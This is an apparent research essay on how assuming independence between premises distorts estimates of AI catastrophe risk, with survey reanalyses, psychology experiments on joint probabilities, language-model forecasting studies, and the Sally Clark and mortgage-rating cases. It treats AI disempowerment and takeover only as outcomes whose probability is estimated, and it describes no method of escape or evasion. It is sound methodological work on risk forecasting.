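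Another problem is how the author handled Soares's answers. Soares gave 95% for premises 2 and 3 together, and 95% for premises 4 to 6 together. The author divided each figure evenly among its premises, which turned two answers into five very high ones and probably strengthened the correlations.

A cruder comparison avoids that step. Ten reviewers gave separate figures for hard alignment and for disempowerment. The five who thought hard alignment most likely put disempowerment at 76% on average, and the other five put it at 35%. The second group includes Thorstad, who gave 0.1% and 0.5%. Without him its average is still only 44%, so the direction of the gap doesn't depend on one outlier, though ten people are too few for its exact size to mean much.

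None of this shows that any reviewer made a mistake. Carlsmith's premises are conditional, so a reviewer who gave 75% to hard alignment and 80% to disempowerment may have conditioned correctly. Across a group, pessimists about one question can tend to be pessimists about the other even if no member would change their mind about institutions on learning that alignment was hard. That kind of dependence within one person's beliefs can also exist without a correlation across the group.

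The pattern suggests why conditioning is difficult. The author thinks that rules of thumb affect how people judge several premises at once. Someone who believes that big changes tend to come suddenly will expect alignment to fail abruptly as systems improve, and will also expect a takeover to be too fast to stop. If they then imagine being wrong about alignment, they should also become less sure of the rule of thumb. In practice they may change only their answer about alignment and remain just as sure of the rule.

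Disagreement with other people makes this worse. The reviewer Ben Garfinkel gave hard alignment a probability of 15% and disempowerment 30%. If alignment turned out to be hard, that would be evidence in favour of the people who had expected it, and their figures for disempowerment were much higher. The post compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days. The trader should then hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, even with a new argument for doing so. Garfinkel's 30% may already allow for this, since it is a conditional figure, but we can't tell from the number alone.

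The post also offers a theorem about idealized reasoners called logical inductors. If a simple process keeps producing statements, and such a reasoner supposes that the first *n* are true, its confidence in the next one approaches certainty as *n* grows. This supports the general idea, but it is a long-run result and implies nothing definite about an argument with two premises. The post's author had often seen people say that estimates made in stages come out too low in practice, but had not seen good evidence for it.

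### When conditional numbers move together

Replacing P(F) with P(F|H) doesn't remove every assumption of independence, because an estimator may be unsure of both P(H) and P(F|H), and the two uncertainties can be linked. Suppose the right value for each is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The average product is 0.25 if the values vary independently, but 0.34 if they are always both high or both low. An estimator who multiplies the best single guesses, 0.5 and 0.5, gets 0.25 in either case.

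In a real example, the ten reviewers' estimates average 50% for hard alignment and 55% for disempowerment, and the product of those averages is 28%. Multiplying each reviewer's two figures first and then averaging the results gives 34%. Someone who gives all ten reviewers equal weight and wants the probability of both steps should use 34%, because that calculation keeps each reviewer's two answers paired.

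### A reanalysis that separated the answers

In 2022 a health economist made the opposite choice in an entry for an essay contest on AI risk. The economist asked 42 readers of LessWrong and similar sites, 14 of them self-described experts, for the probability of each premise in a version of Carlsmith's argument. A program then picked one respondent's answer to the first premise at random, another's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied them, repeating this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and the headline estimate was 1.6%. The economist concluded that the risk is probably low.

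Picking each answer separately breaks any link between one person's answers. A commenter illustrated this with two imaginary people, one who gives 10% to each of six steps and one who gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we instead draw each step's answer at random from one of the two people, most draws are a mix that neither person believes and include several of the 10% answers, so the average is only 2.6%.

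The economist agreed that this was the strongest objection to the essay, but defended the method on three grounds. First, nobody had made a strong theoretical case that any particular premises were closely correlated. Second, survey answers were correlated more often than chance would explain, but most of those correlations involved the alignment premise. Third, a version of the model with some steps merged still produced many low-risk worlds.

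The defence is weakest on the point most relevant to H and F, because a correlation that mainly involves the alignment premise is the kind that would link alignment difficulty with the failure to contain it. Merging steps also doesn't test the effect of the remaining steps varying together.

Another commenter proposed a better check, which was to multiply each respondent's own answers and compare. The economist did so:

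| Method | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers drawn separately from different people | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Separating the answers lowers the simple average by 45%. Part of that difference arises because some respondents skipped questions, but this is still the most direct measurement anyone has made of how assuming independence changes a set of AI-risk estimates. The economist thought an error of about that size was tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

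The table also shows that most of the drop to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean of odds, not from dependence. The geometric mean of odds gives very low estimates more influence than a simple average does. There are arguments for combining experts' forecasts this way, but it isn't right for someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% and wants a single probability. That person should say about 5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives about 1%.

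The survey also contains some evidence against the idea that people underestimate dependence. Respondents estimated the overall probability of catastrophe as well as the probability of each step, and the product of the steps roughly matched the overall figure. If people consistently set their conditional probabilities too low, we might expect the product to be lower. But respondents could see that the answers ought to match, so some may have adjusted one to fit the other.

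### What people say about two events at once

Psychologists have studied how people judge joint probabilities for more than 50 years, usually with independent events. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of events. In a well-known version, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the run of seven, although its chance is 0.9⁷, or 48%. People overestimated the probability that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the probability that at least one would.

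Later experiments measured the size of the error. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) showed 29 students marbles drawn from five boxes, then asked how likely it was to draw particular marbles from two boxes at once. The students judged single boxes fairly well, but their joint estimates were too high by 17 to 18 percentage points on average. More practice with the boxes didn't reduce the error. In a second experiment with 41 students, the error was 20 points for those who worked from memory and 8 points for those who could see their own estimates for the single boxes.

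Many of the students' answers fit a weighted average of the two events' probabilities, with about 80% of the weight on the less likely event and 20% on the more likely one. In an earlier illustration, P(H) was 0.1, P(F) was 0.26, and the true joint probability was 0.08. Multiplying P(H) by P(F) gives 0.026, which is far too low. The weighted average gives 0.13, which is impossible because the joint probability can't exceed P(H), the probability that alignment is hard.

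The direction of the error may depend on how people make the estimate. People asked directly for the probability that alignment is hard and institutions fail will probably give too high a number, whereas people who estimate each probability separately and multiply them will get too low a number if the dependence is positive. The experiments in which people overestimated conjunctions are therefore poor evidence against Yudkowsky, who was describing people who multiply.

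Marbles drawn from separate boxes are independent, so they can't show whether people notice dependence. *The Probabilities of Unique Events* (Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird, 2012) used real events that affect each other. The study gave 39 people recruited online 16 pairs of events each. According to a separate group of judges, the first event made the second more likely in half the pairs and less likely in the other half. Participants estimated the probability of each event and of both happening. The last column of this table multiplies their average estimates for the single events.

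| Pair | First event | Second event | Both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First makes second less likely* | | | | |
| Greece recovers fully; Greece has to leave the EU | 33% | 33% | 25% | 11% |
| Scientists cure Parkinson's disease; the number of patients triples | 39% | 32% | 25% | 12% |
| Average of all eight pairs | 39% | 34% | 29% | 13% |
| *First makes second more likely* | | | | |
| The US economy picks up; Obama wins re-election | 36% | 55% | 38% | 20% |
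| Millions live past 100; genetics ends the shortage of donor organs | 36% | 38% | 37% | 14% |
| Average of all eight pairs | 41% | 41% | 37% | 17% |

People who allowed for dependence would estimate a joint probability below the product in the first group and above it in the second. These participants gave slightly more than twice the product in both. They gave a 25% chance that Greece would both recover fully and have to leave the EU, though the two events nearly exclude each other. This is some of the best evidence that people neglect dependence, but the calculation uses averages over all participants, and the experiment established only the direction of each dependence, not its strength.

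Multiplication was also common. On 28% of trials, the joint estimate was close to the product of the participant's two single probabilities, which would have been right only if the events were independent. The three estimates contradicted one another on 56% of trials. Contradictions were rarer when participants gave the single probabilities first (51% of trials) than when they gave the joint probability first (62%). Khemlani and colleagues attribute this difference to people multiplying the numbers they had just written down. Someone estimating AI risk from a list of premises is in a similar position, because they also give each premise a probability before combining them.

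People use several strategies to estimate joint probabilities, according to *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981), which compared events with and without causal links. In the second marble experiment, eight of the 20 students who could see their own estimates hardly ever gave a joint probability that was impossibly high, and six nearly always did. *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions* (2025) reports that overestimation is still the typical result.

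These participants were mostly students and online workers, and people who publish estimates of AI risk may do better. But some training in statistics is not enough to prevent the error, since most of the students in the marble experiments had taken at least one statistics course. One superforecaster surveyed by McCaslin and colleagues raised their probability of extinction a hundredfold when supposing that an earlier disaster had happened, so experienced forecasters can adjust a great deal. We can't check whether they adjust enough, because nobody knows how large the adjustment should be.

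### Hearing the same evidence twice

In a separate set of experiments, Enke and Zimmermann found that many people treat reports with a common source as if they were independent (*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, 2019). Participants had to estimate an unknown number, and four computers each produced an independent, imperfect signal of it. Some participants saw all four signals. The others saw the first computer's signal and three reports, each of which averaged that signal with the signal from a different computer.

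The participants who saw averaged reports could work out all four signals and give each a weight of 25%. If they simply averaged the reports, the first computer's signal would get 62.5%, because it was in every report. Enke and Zimmermann scored answers from 0, for someone who undid the overlap completely, to 1, for someone who ignored it. Among the 47 participants in the main group with overlapping reports, the median score was 0.68, so the typical participant gave the first signal about half the total weight. The median was still 0.65 when people were paid more. Among the 47 whose reports didn't overlap, it was 0.05.

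In a simpler version of the problem, the median fell to 0. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* reports that most participants had the mathematical skill to solve the full problem but approached it the wrong way, and that drawing their attention to the overlap made a large difference. These results are encouraging for people who have only two premises to consider.

The experiment is about dependence between pieces of evidence, whereas P(F|H) is about dependence between events, and people who neglect one kind may not neglect the other. The experiment also doesn't imply that estimates will be too low, because the error can go in either direction. If five commentators all got their view from one essay, a person who counts them as five separate opinions will become too pessimistic if they predict disaster and too optimistic if they are reassuring.

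AI systems can add to the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines their own judgement with an AI system's advice and treats the two as independent. If both rely on the same information, the person counts it twice. An estimator who has read the main essays on AI risk and then asks a chatbot trained on those essays for a second opinion fits this model well.

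### Language models as forecasters

Language models break the rules for joint probabilities less often than people do, at least on some tests. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which GPT-5 rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts in 18.8% of judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

Forecasting is harder when several forecasts have to fit together. Developers usually have a model answer each question separately, and nothing makes the answers consistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, although every win by five points is also a win by at least one. Such inconsistencies are normal, according to the paper. A team that gets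 P(H) from one group of experts and P(F) from another has the same weakness.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on stock returns. They treated each model's probabilities as betting odds and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting contradictions among them. For the model they studied most closely, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed profit on questions about one stock's next-day return was about 0.2 cents per dollar staked. When they gave the model data on two stocks and added questions about both at once, the profit rose 0.24 cents above what the questions about each stock alone allowed. Questions with richer logical connections produced more contradictions even when the number of questions stayed the same.

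That model dates from August 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The test also can't detect the error of treating H and F as independent. A model that always multiplied its probabilities for the two stocks would give more consistent answers, and so look better, even if the stocks nearly always moved together.

A good forecasting record doesn't rule out the error either, because scores on single questions don't reveal it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hidden coin that decides whether every later coin in a series lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The example is about how to score forecasters, but it also illustrates dependence. A forecaster who says 50% for every toss is perfectly calibrated, but if they multiply those probabilities, they will put the chance of ten heads in a row at about 1 in 1,000. The correct figure is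 nearly nine times higher, because each head is evidence that the hidden coin made heads more likely on every toss.

### Two failures with known outcomes

In the trial of Sally Clark, the expert witness squared the chance of one cot death to get the chance of two. Ray Hill, a mathematician at the University of Salford, later estimated that after one cot death in a family, a sibling was between 10 and 22 times as likely as an average baby to die the same way. Squaring is correct only if the deaths are independent, which would make that factor 1. With the witness's starting figure of 1 in 8,500, Hill's range raises the chance of two deaths from 1 in 73 million to between 1 in 7 million and 1 in 3 million. That still implies far fewer double deaths than occurred, because the starting figure was also too low for an average family.

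The ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis failed in a similar way on a much larger scale. Banks pooled risky mortgages and sold claims on the pool in layers, the safest of which would lose money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver illustrates the problem with a pool of five mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default. If the safest layer loses money only when all five default, its risk is about 1 in 3.2 million if the defaults are independent, and 1 in 20 if they always happen together. Defaults are not independent in practice, because a nationwide fall in house prices makes many borrowers default at once.

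According to Silver, the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave the top-rated versions of one complex type of security a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. The agencies assumed that defaults were related, but much more weakly than they proved to be. They also underestimated how many individual borrowers would default, so underestimating dependence explains only part of the error.

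Both cases show that experts can make this mistake when a great deal depends on the answer, and that the result can be wrong by a large factor. They don't show how common the mistake is. People know about Clark's trial and the mortgage ratings because they ended so badly, while calculations that handled dependence correctly, or that wrongly assumed independence but did little harm, rarely become famous. To find out how often AI-risk estimators make the mistake, researchers would have to choose estimators without first looking at their answers, ask each of them for P(H), P(F) and P(F|H) on separate occasions, and check whether they multiplied P(H) by P(F) or by P(F|H).
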